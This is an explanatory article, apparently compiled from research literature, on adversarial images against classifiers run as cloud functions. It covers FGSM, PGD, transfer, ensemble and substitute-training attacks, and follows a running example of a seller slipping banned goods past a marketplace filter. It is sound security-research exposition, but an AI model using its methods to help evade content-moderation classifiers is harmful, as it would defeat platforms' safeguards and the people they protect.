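# Adversarial images against classifiers served through cloud functions

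## What is an adversarial image, and how does a cloud function classify an upload?

An adversarial image is one that has been deliberately changed so that a classifier mislabels it, usually while it looks the same to a person. The classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "ostrich", or "permitted" or "banned". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly tell, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled the altered pictures shown in the paper as ostriches. Later models have the same weakness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports it for most convolutional networks, the family that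 includes AlexNet.

Many classifiers now run as online services. One cheap way to run them is as a cloud function, which is code that a cloud provider starts on request, scales automatically and bills by use. This is also called serverless computing, although the code still runs on servers. An outsider can only send images to the classifier's endpoint, the network address that accepts an image and returns the answer, and cannot inspect the classifier itself. The effect of an adversarial image depends partly on how small changes to an image affect the classifier's output and partly on how the service processes the file between upload and label.

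### The path of one request

Suppose an online marketplace uses a classifier to keep banned goods out of its listings, and a seller uploads a photograph. The browser sends the file over an encrypted connection to a gateway, which can check who is calling and how often before passing the request to the cloud function. Amazon Web Services (AWS) explains that developers can set up this gateway for Lambda, its cloud-function service, with a product named API Gateway. AWS's *Lambda quotas* lists a 6 MB limit on requests when the caller waits for the answer. A larger photograph must be made smaller first or sent to a storage service that triggers the function when the file arrives.

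The platform then needs an instance, which is a running copy of the function. If none is free, it creates one by downloading the code, starting an isolated environment and running the developer's initialisation code, which for a classifier usually means loading the model into memory. This is called a cold start. If an earlier instance is idle, the platform reuses it, which is called a warm start and is much quicker. According to AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle*, cold starts typically occur in under 1% of invocations and last from under 100 milliseconds to over a second. Those figures cover all Lambda functions, and one that has to load a large network may well take longer than most. After the function responds, the platform freezes the instance until another request arrives. Lambda ends every instance within a few hours, even if it is still receiving requests.

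When traffic rises, the platform starts more instances, up to 1,000 new ones every ten seconds per function. By default, each instance handles one request at a time, though AWS now also sells a variant, Web Functions, whose instances can each handle many at once. Two uploads from the same seller a second apart may therefore reach different instances, and neither the seller nor the developer chooses which.

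Data left in a function's instance can persist for hours, as AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies* notes, but a developer cannot count on finding it again. AWS's *Designing Lambda applications* tells developers to assume that the environment lasts for a single invocation and to put permanent data in an outside store, such as a database. The developer can keep the model in the instance, because every copy loads the same one, but has to store any record of who uploaded what elsewhere. AWS charges per request and per millisecond of running time, at a rate that depends on the memory the developer has allocated, so the function's owner pays for an attacker's requests too.

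Other providers work similarly. Google Cloud describes a Cloud Run service as a stable web endpoint backed by stateless, automatically scaled instances. *Serverless AI Security* (Pathade, Dhimam and colleagues, 2026) lists the same traits as characteristic of serverless platforms, which it takes to include Microsoft's Azure Functions.

Inside the instance, the function decodes the JPEG or PNG into a grid of pixels, each with a red, green and blue value from 0 to 255. It resizes and crops the grid to the shape the model expects, often 224 × 224 pixels. Then it normalises the values, typically by dividing by 255, subtracting a fixed average for each colour and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. These steps, called preprocessing, can alter an attacker's changes before the model receives them. Resizing and cropping also discard most of the data in a large photograph. A 12-megapixel image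 holds 36 million colour values, and a model with a 224 × 224 input receives 150,528 (224 × 224 × 3).

The model passes these numbers through its layers and produces one raw score per label. A formula called softmax turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into confidence values that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The function returns the label with the highest value, or a short list of labels with their confidences, and the marketplace accepts or rejects the listing.

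Image classifiers have run in cloud functions since at least 2017. *Serving deep learning models in a serverless platform* (2017) describes three of them on Lambda behind API Gateway, with model files of 5 to 98 MB and peak memory use of 85 to 429 MB. The experimenters packaged the test image with the function to exclude download time, so they timed the model but not a real upload. Lambda then offered at most 1,536 MB of memory. It now offers 10,240 MB and accepts code packages of up to 10 GB in container form. Size was still enough of a problem in 2023 that Gallego, Odyurt and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Inference on Serverless Platforms Using Model Decomposition*, split ResNet50, a common image classifier, into slices and ran them one after another. Both studies concern speed, memory and cost, and neither tested an adversarial image.

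### A formal definition

Let $x$ be the list of $d$ colour values that make up the resized image, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $y$ be its correct label and $f(x)$ the label that the classifier chooses, with normalisation counted as part of $f$. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, which is a list of $d$ small changes. If the classifier got the original right, then $x + \delta$ is an adversarial image when

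$$f(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

The first condition makes the attack untargeted, because any wrong label satisfies it. A targeted attack replaces it with $f(x+\delta) = t$, where $t$ is a label the attacker chose in advance. For a filter with only two labels, the two goals are the same, because the only wrong label for a banned item is "permitted". With a thousand labels, the targeted goal is much harder to achieve. The third condition keeps the result a valid image by requiring every pixel value to lie between black and full intensity.

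The second condition sets the perturbation limit, $\varepsilon$, and it needs a way to measure size. Two norms dominate the research:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An L∞ limit of 4/255 allows every colour value in the image to change, but none by more than four of the 255 steps between black and full intensity. An L2 limit caps the overall size of the change and lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. Changing all 150,528 values by 4/255 gives an L2 norm of about 6.1. The same L2 limit would also allow the attacker to turn twelve pixels from pure black to pure white and leave the rest alone. To a person, the first image would probably look untouched, while the second would have a dozen white specks. Neither norm measures what people notice, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry,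 Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which uses L∞, names better measures of perceptual similarity as an important direction for future research.

Szegedy and colleagues originally posed the problem the other way round, fixing the target label and looking for the smallest L2 change that would produce it. This is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the model's loss on the target label, and searched over the weighting. On AlexNet, the root-mean-square distortion per pixel averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or less than two of the 255 steps in pixel value.

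They also trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digits, until it made no errors on its training images. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 made it misclassify every one of those images, while random noise of size 0.3, about five times as large, made it misclassify 5%.

### Why many tiny changes add up

So the direction of a change matters far more than its size, and a linear model is enough to show why. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this the centre of their account. Take a classifier that computes a single score,

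$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b = \sum_i w_i x_i + b,$$

and answers "permitted" when the score is above zero. A perturbation changes the score by $w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$. If no value may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker gains most by moving every value the full distance in the direction of its weight: up where the weight is positive, down where it is negative. In symbols, $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the score rises by

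$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, d,$$

where $m$ is the average absolute weight.

A 224 × 224 colour image has $d = 150{,}528$. With $m = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 4/255 \approx 0.0157$, the score rises by $0.0157 \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 2.36$. Each value contributes only a tiny part of that rise, but the total can change the label. If the score started at −1 and the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, the probability of "permitted" rises from 27% to 80%.

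Random noise of the same size does almost nothing. Suppose that all the weights have absolute value 0.001 and that a coin toss decides whether each colour value moves up or down by 4/255. Each term in the sum is then $+\varepsilon m$ or $-\varepsilon m$ with equal chance, and the average total is zero. The typical distance from zero comes from the variance. Each term has variance $(\varepsilon m)^2$, the variances of independent terms add, and so the standard deviation of the sum is

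$$\sqrt{d\,(\varepsilon m)^2} = \varepsilon\, m \sqrt{d} \approx 0.006.$$

The aligned perturbation has a larger effect than the random one by a factor of $d/\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{d}$, here about 388. Similarly, someone who takes 150,528 steps forward ends up far from the start, while someone who tosses a coin before each step to choose between forward and backward typically ends up about 388 steps away. To match the aligned perturbation, random noise would have to be about 388 times stronger, making it about six times as large as the full range of pixel intensity.

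The factor is somewhat smaller when the weights are unequal. It equals $\|w\|_1 / \|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and is about 310 for weights that follow a bell curve around zero. The growth with $d$ also assumes that the average weight stays the same, but a model built for larger images may well have smaller weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed along the signs of its weights, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. That limit is large and the changes are visible, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read the perturbed ones easily.

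### From a linear model to a deep one: FGSM and PGD

A deep network has no single weight per pixel. It does have a gradient. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as the model with parameters $\theta$ becomes less confident in the correct label. For small changes,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),$$

and the gradient $\nabla_x L$ now stands where $w$ stood. It gives, for each colour value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The best move under an L∞ limit follows from the same reasoning as before, and it is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

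$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attacker then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. For a targeted attack, the attacker steps in the opposite direction to reduce the loss on the target label. Under an L2 limit, the best step follows the gradient itself, $\varepsilon\, \nabla_x L / \|\nabla_x L\|_2$. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this version as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

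The attack takes about as much computation as one step of training, since both use backpropagation to compute the gradient. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues got a small neural network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. They also trained a network of this kind on digits with random $\pm\varepsilon$ noise added, to see whether that would make it more resistant. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images. This fits the coin-toss arithmetic, because random noise almost never resembles the aligned perturbation and so training on it prepares a network poorly for the attack.

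Researchers dispute how far the linear picture holds for deep networks. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of possible images into regions and behave exactly linearly inside each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an original image and its FGSM counterpart lay in different regions, and that a straight line from the image in the FGSM direction tended to cross more boundaries than one in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. This is a good objection to linearity as the full cause of adversarial images, but a gradient still adds up many small effects, unlike noise, and FGSM still works on these networks.

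Curvature does limit what one big step can achieve. The 2018 survey cites a measurement by Kurakin and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which FGSM produced error rates of 63–69% for limits between 2 and 32 steps of pixel intensity. Sixteen times the budget bought very little. The remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each, which is projected gradient descent (PGD):

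$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the limit to the nearest permitted one. Under L∞, the projection clips each colour value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and to the range from 0 to 1.

A toy model with two pixels shows the difference. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the pixels, in units of $\varepsilon$, so that each must stay between −1 and 1, and let the loss be $a + b - 3ab$. At the start, $(0, 0)$, the loss is 0 and rises as either $a$ or $b$ increases. FGSM therefore moves to $(1, 1)$, where the loss is −1, so the attack has made the classifier more confident in the right answer.

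PGD with steps of 0.25 from the same start does only a little better. It moves to $(0.25, 0.25)$ and then $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the slope reverses, so it alternates between those two points at a loss of about 0.3. From a random starting point such as $(0.2, -0.1)$, it moves through $(0.45, 0.15)$, $(0.7, -0.1)$ and $(0.95, -0.35)$, reaches the limit on $a$, and arrives at $(1, -1)$ after six steps, where the loss is 3, the highest that the limit allows.

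For this reason, PGD usually starts from random points. Mądry and colleagues took images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses for any one image were close together, without extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that attacks relying only on gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. However, the images were small, and they granted that gradient-based attacks might miss isolated points with much higher loss. A failed PGD attack therefore does not prove that no adversarial image exists within the limit. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes that PGD has nonetheless become the standard benchmark attack.

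In all these attacks, the researchers had a local copy of the model. FGSM and PGD use the gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights, which an endpoint does not expose.

### What the attacker knows and wants

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, including any defences, and black-box if the attacker can send queries but knows little or nothing else. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

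How someone can attack a classifier behind an endpoint depends on their access. An attacker with the weights can run FGSM or PGD directly, and a developer who deploys a published model unchanged has in effect published the weights too. An attacker with score access sees confidence values, so a drop in "banned" from 0.93 to 0.91 after a small change gives a hint about which direction to go. With label access, the attacker sees only "banned" until the label flips, so each reply carries far less information. An attacker at any of these levels can also compute a perturbation on a surrogate model, which they hold and use in place of the target. Knowledge of the preprocessing is a separate matter, because someone may know the model exactly and still not know how the function resizes an upload.

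Attackers' goals also vary. The marketplace seller wants the filter to pass a banned item, while a rival might want it to block a harmless listing. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that classifiers mistook for speed-limit signs, and people in glasses whom high-security systems misidentified.

The seller's situation differs from the textbook definition, mostly in the seller's favor. The picture must still show buyers what is for sale, but nobody will compare it with an untouched original, so the change doesn't have to be invisible. A small $\varepsilon$ makes experiments comparable, but real attackers don't have to keep to it. The seller can also choose among many photographs and needs only one to get through.

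NIST calls the use of adversarial images evasion, meaning that the attacker changes the input image but not the trained model. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. Model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, uses queries to learn the model's architecture or parameters.

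## Why does an image made to fool one model fool another?

In a transfer attack, an attacker who cannot obtain a classifier's weights computes a perturbation on another model and uploads the altered image. This often works even when the two models differ in design and were trained on different photographs, as Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013. Nearly all the evidence on why it works comes from models that researchers ran themselves. A few findings come from commercial image services, and none from cloud functions.

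*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) breaks a transfer attack into three choices: a surrogate model, the data used to train it, and an algorithm to attack it. The marketplace seller might take a public image classifier and retrain it on photographs of banned and permitted goods. The seller has this model's weights, so FGSM and PGD work on it as usual. The seller then uploads the altered photograph once.

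Saving an adversarial image to a file can weaken the attack, because the file stores pixel intensities only as whole numbers and JPEG compression changes them further. Several studies skip this step and test pixel values that an ordinary image file couldn't store. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, recommend saving the images before testing them.

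The linear classifier from earlier shows how much of an attack can survive the move. Suppose the surrogate has weights $\hat w$, so that the seller changes each colour value by $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat w_i)$. Where the two models' weights have the same sign, the change raises the target's score, and where the signs differ it lowers the score. If all the target's weights have the same absolute size $m$ and the signs match on a share $a$ of the inputs, the score rises by

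$$\varepsilon\, m\, d\,(2a - 1).$$

With 60% of the signs matching, the score moves by a fifth of 2.36, or about 0.47. Random noise of the same size typically moves it by 0.006, so even a poor surrogate does nearly 80 times better than noise. That may still not be enough to get the item through. A score that started at −1 would reach only −0.53, which raises the probability of "permitted" from 27% to 37%. The seller would need signs that match on at least 71% of inputs, or a perturbation limit of 9/255 instead of 4/255. Transfer experiments commonly allow 16/255.

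### Aligned gradients

In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, work out what happens when an attacker takes the best small L2 step on a surrogate with loss $\hat L$. The target's own loss $L$ rises by about

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2\, R, \qquad R = \frac{\nabla_x \hat L \cdot \nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x \hat L\|_2\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2}.$$

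$R$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, in which case the attack does as much damage as one computed on the target itself, and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case the attack does not transfer. In the linear example with weights of equal size, $R$ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the same fifth as before. The formula also contains the size of the target's gradient, which does not depend on the surrogate. For the same $R$, a target whose loss changes more steeply is easier to fool.

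Demontis and colleagues tested transfer attacks on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones, using several kinds of model from linear classifiers to small neural networks, and never queried the targets. The better the surrogate's and target's gradients aligned, the closer the transfer attack came to a direct attack on the target. Surrogates trained on a fifth as much data worked about as well. The attacks even fooled random forests, which have no gradient. One decision tree branched on whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

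Attacks built on simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average. A complex model's loss surface has many small bumps that depend on its particular training images, and an attack that exploits one of them may not raise the target's loss. This finding may not extend to large networks. On commercial services, Mao and colleagues found that attacks from a surrogate of medium depth could transfer better than those from shallower or deeper ones, although they measured complexity by layers and parameters, not by regularisation.

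### Why the gradients agree

Alignment measures transfer but doesn't explain it, since there is no obvious reason for two networks that start from different random weights to develop similar gradients. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the similarity to the data. It defines a feature as any function $g(x)$ of the image. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)] > 0$. It is fragile, or "non-robust", if an attacker can destroy that correlation with permitted changes $\delta$, so that $\mathbb{E}[\min_\delta y\,g(x+\delta)]$ is no longer positive. A faint texture that people never notice could be both. Training rewards a network for using every useful feature, so two networks trained on similar data will probably pick up many of the same fragile ones.

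The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" assigned each class of CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog was labelled a cat. A targeted attack then altered each image until a standard network gave it the assigned label, and a new network was trained on the altered images with those labels. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. Yet the new network classified 43.7% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training.

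Choosing the wrong labels at random gave a higher accuracy, 63.3%, but the lower figure from the fixed rule is stronger evidence. With random labels, the network might have learned a little from the visible content. Under the fixed rule, that content points to the wrong answer, so the network must have learned from the perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with ResNet-50. The better an architecture then did on ordinary test images, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial images fooled normally trained networks of the same architecture. The sample is small, but a result by Nakkiran, which they cite, points the same way. Nakkiran built adversarial perturbations that did not transfer, and networks could not learn a good classifier from them. This result also means that fragile features explain transfer better than they explain adversarial images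 in general.

Fragile features do not fully explain transfer either. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial images, makes the network rely less on fragile features. Yet *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained networks make better surrogates than standard ones, because perturbations made with them disrupt broad visual concepts that many models use. If the limit on perturbation size is large enough, an attacker can apparently also damage shared features that are not especially fragile.

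A newer explanation is based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap. An attacker can then disturb one feature by slightly changing many unrelated ones that overlap with it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found in toy models that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness changed superposition. It also ran tests on a ResNet18. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), correlations in the data determine which features overlap, so networks trained on similar data have similar vulnerabilities. Its evidence includes image classifiers with deliberately narrow internal layers, and it concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. This account, like that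 of Ilyas and colleagues, attributes transfer to the data, but it explains differently how a perturbation works inside the network.

Adversarial images also transfer better between models with similar architectures. *Defense That Attacks* found strong transfer within model families, such as from a small to a larger version of EfficientNet. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tested models that compare satellite images taken at different times. PGD images fooled the model they were computed on 88.11% of the time and other models 4.43% of the time on average. The highest transfer rate, 26.59%, was between two models with the same type of encoder, though the rate in the opposite direction was only 12.76%.

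Sharing an architecture does not guarantee that an adversarial image will transfer between two models. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found weak transfer between a standard network and an adversarially trained one with the same architecture, and stronger transfer between adversarially trained networks with different architectures. Transfer seems to depend more on what the models have learned than on how their layers are arranged.

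### How attackers improve transfer

A perturbation can fit its surrogate so closely that it transfers poorly to other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions, mostly with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 images and a perturbation limit of 16/255. One-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time, while a version that repeats it in small steps, much like PGD, reached 99.6%. The order reversed on other models. For example, FGSM fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 54.6% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the repeated version. Mao and colleagues also found that single-step attacks worked better than repeated ones on commercial services.

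A toy calculation shows what an attacker would want to keep and what to discard. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part with squared length 1 and a private part with squared length 4, and that the private parts are at right angles to everything else. The cosine between any two models is then 1/5, or 0.2. If the attacker averages the gradients of $K$ surrogates, the shared part stays the same and the private part shrinks, so the cosine with the target becomes

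$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{5\,(1 + 4/K)}}.$$

Four surrogates raise it to 0.32 and sixteen to 0.40. It cannot exceed 0.45, because the target has a component that no surrogate shares.

An ensemble attack does this averaging directly by attacking several surrogates at once. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that averaging the models' raw scores works better than averaging their probabilities or losses. The surrogates have to differ from one another. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that ensembles made by randomly altering a single network tended to do worse than other ensembles, which they attribute to a lack of diversity.

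Momentum averages over time. Each step follows a running total of gradients instead of the latest one:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big),$$

where $\mu$ controls how long old gradients count. A direction that keeps reversing largely cancels out, while one that persists builds up. The reversals probably come from small wrinkles in the surrogate's loss surface that another model lacks. Later attacks also average gradients from neighbouring points and look for flat regions of high loss, because a flat peak is more likely to overlap with high loss on a slightly different model.

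With random input transformations, the attacker resizes, pads, shifts or distorts the image before computing each gradient. This averages over different versions of the image, so the perturbation cannot depend on exactly where each pixel falls in the surrogate. It may also help the perturbation keep working after the target resizes the image.

Attackers can also improve transfer by using a loss on the network's internal features. A network's middle layers represent shapes and textures that other networks also use, while its final layer depends heavily on its own labels and training. The attacker therefore tries to disrupt the middle-layer features that matter most for recognising the object. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that such losses considerably improved momentum attacks on unseen models and worked well with input transformations,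 though they sometimes slightly reduced success on the surrogate.

The table gives average success rates against three convolutional networks and four vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches. None of these models had special defences. The averages are calculated from the results of Wang, Ge and colleagues and exclude the surrogates.

| Attack | Main idea | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
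|---|---|---:|---:|
| FGSM | One large step | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| Repeated FGSM | Many small steps | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| DIM | Momentum with random resizing and padding | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| FIA | An early loss on important features | 59.1% | 24.7% |
| BFA | A later loss on features | 90.4% | 73.5% |
| Basic ensemble | Momentum on four convolutional surrogates | not applicable | 54.4% |
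| OPS | Many random transformations and perturbations | 98.7% | 94.8% |

So a single ResNet-50 can now serve as the surrogate for almost every image in this test, even when the target is a transformer. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) supports this, reporting 89.9% average success in its own tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Its method searches for changes in the compressed representation of an image-generating model, which favours smooth changes over fine noise.

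The ranking of methods is less certain than the overall rise. Several newer gradient attacks did worse than an older one in the same benchmark, apparently because their inventors had compared them with weak rivals. Attacks are also hard to compare because they use different amounts of computing. An attack that averages 50 transformed copies per step does about 50 times the work of one that uses a single copy. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) proposes counting copies so that researchers can tell whether an attack does better because of its transformation or because it uses more computing. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that methods that search for the best transformations for each image need much more computing than those with a single fixed type.

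Wang, Zheng and colleagues object that a perturbation of 16/255 may damage the picture so much that many models fail without sharing any particular weakness. They prefer 4/255 and count only images that every model classified correctly beforehand. The benchmark counts any wrong answer, including mistakes that a model would have made on the clean image. Their objection is a good reason not to treat the benchmark's highest figures as evidence for shared features. It matters less for the marketplace, because the seller does not care why the filter failed.

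### Why a chosen label transfers less well

Suppose a target model scores a photograph 10 for "panda", 8 for "bear" and 2 for "ostrich". An attack computed on the target could lower "panda" by 15 and raise "ostrich" by 15. If an attack computed on a surrogate has only a fifth of that effect, "panda" falls to 7 and "ostrich" rises to 5. The target then answers "bear", so the attack succeeds if the goal was any wrong label but fails if the goal was "ostrich". A small change in any of many directions can be enough to produce a wrong label, but producing a particular one requires the direction toward that label to be similar in both models.

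In the benchmark, OPS had an average success rate of 96.5% across the seven unseen models when any error counted, and 23.7% when the models had to give a chosen label. The rate for L2T, which learns combinations of transformations, dropped less, from 85.5% to 77.6%, although the targeted attacks ran for 300 steps and the untargeted ones for 10. At 4/255, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that most attacks had almost no targeted success. The difficulty of forcing a chosen label doesn't protect the marketplace's filter, because it has only two labels and any error produces the other one.

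### When the target starts from public weights

Developers usually download a public model, replace its last layer and train the result on their own pictures, rather than train an image classifier from scratch. This is called transfer learning. An attacker can then use the public model as an unusually close surrogate for the developer's classifier.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, call the public model the teacher and the customised one the student. If the developer freezes the first $K$ layers, the student computes exactly what the teacher computes up to that point. The attacker picks a source image $x$ and an image $x_t$ from the class they want, and solves

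$$\min_{x'} \; \|T_K(x') - T_K(x_t)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x', x) < P,$$

where $T_K$ is the teacher's output at layer $K$, $D$ measures visible distortion and $P$ limits it. If the two outputs matched perfectly, the student would have to give both images the same label, whatever its later layers had learned. In practice the match is only approximate.

The researchers tried this on four students:

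| Student's task | Layers frozen | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | None of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The tasks also differed in their data and distortion limits, so the table alone does not prove that freezing caused the difference. Varying the layer under attack gives better evidence. On traffic signs, success was highest at layer 10, the last frozen layer, and fell at earlier and later layers.

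An ordinary attack on the teacher's own labels made the students misclassify fewer than 0.3% of their images. The teacher was a close surrogate only when the attacker targeted the layers it shared with the student. *Headless Horseman* (2020) also used only a target's feature extractor, without knowing its labels, and cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 40%. Similarly, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks on language models' internal representations transferred well between fine-tuned versions of the same starting model, which had very similar representations.

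An attacker may not know which public model a developer started from. Wang, Yao and colleagues could identify it with a few specially made images when the developer had retrained only the last layer. They correctly matched all seven models retrained this way to the public models they were built from. Retraining more layers makes both identification and attack harder, but it needs more data. With 50 pictures per person, retraining only the last layer of a face recogniser gave 97.69% accuracy, while retraining two more layers gave 19.1%.

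### Training a copy on the target's answers

When no public model is close enough, the attacker can use the endpoint to train one. Papernot and colleagues introduced this method, known as substitute training, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). It needs only label access. The attacker collects a small set of images, asks the target to label them and trains a substitute on the answers. The substitute then suggests which images to ask about next. For each image $x$ that the target labelled $O(x)$, the attacker adds

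$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x)\big),$$

where $F_{O(x)}$ is the substitute's output for that label and $\lambda$ sets the step. The attacker sends the new images to the target, retrains the substitute on the larger set and repeats. After the last round, the attacker runs FGSM or a similar attack on the substitute and transfers the result.

The new images lie in directions where the substitute's answer changes fastest, so the target's labels for them give the most information about where its own answer changes. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) explains that the aim is to approximate the target's decision boundary, not to build the most accurate classifier. A substitute can therefore be worse than the target at the task and still be a good surrogate. The target doesn't need a gradient either, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern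 Machine Learning* (2019) lists decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers among the models that researchers have attacked this way.

The number of queries is the main cost, because each round doubles the set. Starting from $n$ images, $\rho$ rounds take $n \cdot 2^{\rho}$ queries, so 100 images and six rounds take 6,400. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) limits the growth by letting the set double for only the first $\sigma$ rounds and adding a random sample of $\kappa$ new images in each later round. The total becomes

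$$n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa\,(\rho - \sigma).$$

Three rounds of doubling turn the 100 starting images into 800, and the other three rounds add 400 each, for a total of 2,000 queries. The attacker makes these queries only once and can then use the substitute on any number of photographs. A classifier with a thousand labels would probably require far more than 100 starting images, because a substitute can learn little about labels that the target never returns.

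## How often have transferred images fooled commercial image services?

Published success rates for transfer attacks on commercial image services range from 6% to over 90%. These services are classifiers that companies like Google and Amazon run themselves and charge for by the request. The marketplace could buy labels from one instead of deploying its own model. An experimenter who attacks such a service doesn't know its model, training data or preprocessing, so the test is closer to a real attack than a test on local models. The results are evidence about these services, not about cloud functions, where a developer chooses the model, training data and preprocessing.

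Papernot and colleagues tried substitute training on commercial platforms. Goodman (2020) objects in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* that this attack was not fully black-box, because the experimenters had uploaded the training data themselves. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) fooled Clarifai, a ready-made labelling service, with images computed on several surrogates at once (*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*).

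### A hundred cats

Goodman, who worked at Baidu, attacked the services of four other companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. The test used 100 photographs of cats from ImageNet. The surrogate was ResNet-152, a public network of which Goodman retrained only the last layer. The attack was PGD with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \beta\,\|h(x') - h(x)\|_2,$$

where $h$ is the output of the surrogate's last convolutional layer and $\beta$ is a weight. The extra term is a feature loss, which should help the attack transfer if the services had also started from public networks, as Goodman assumed.

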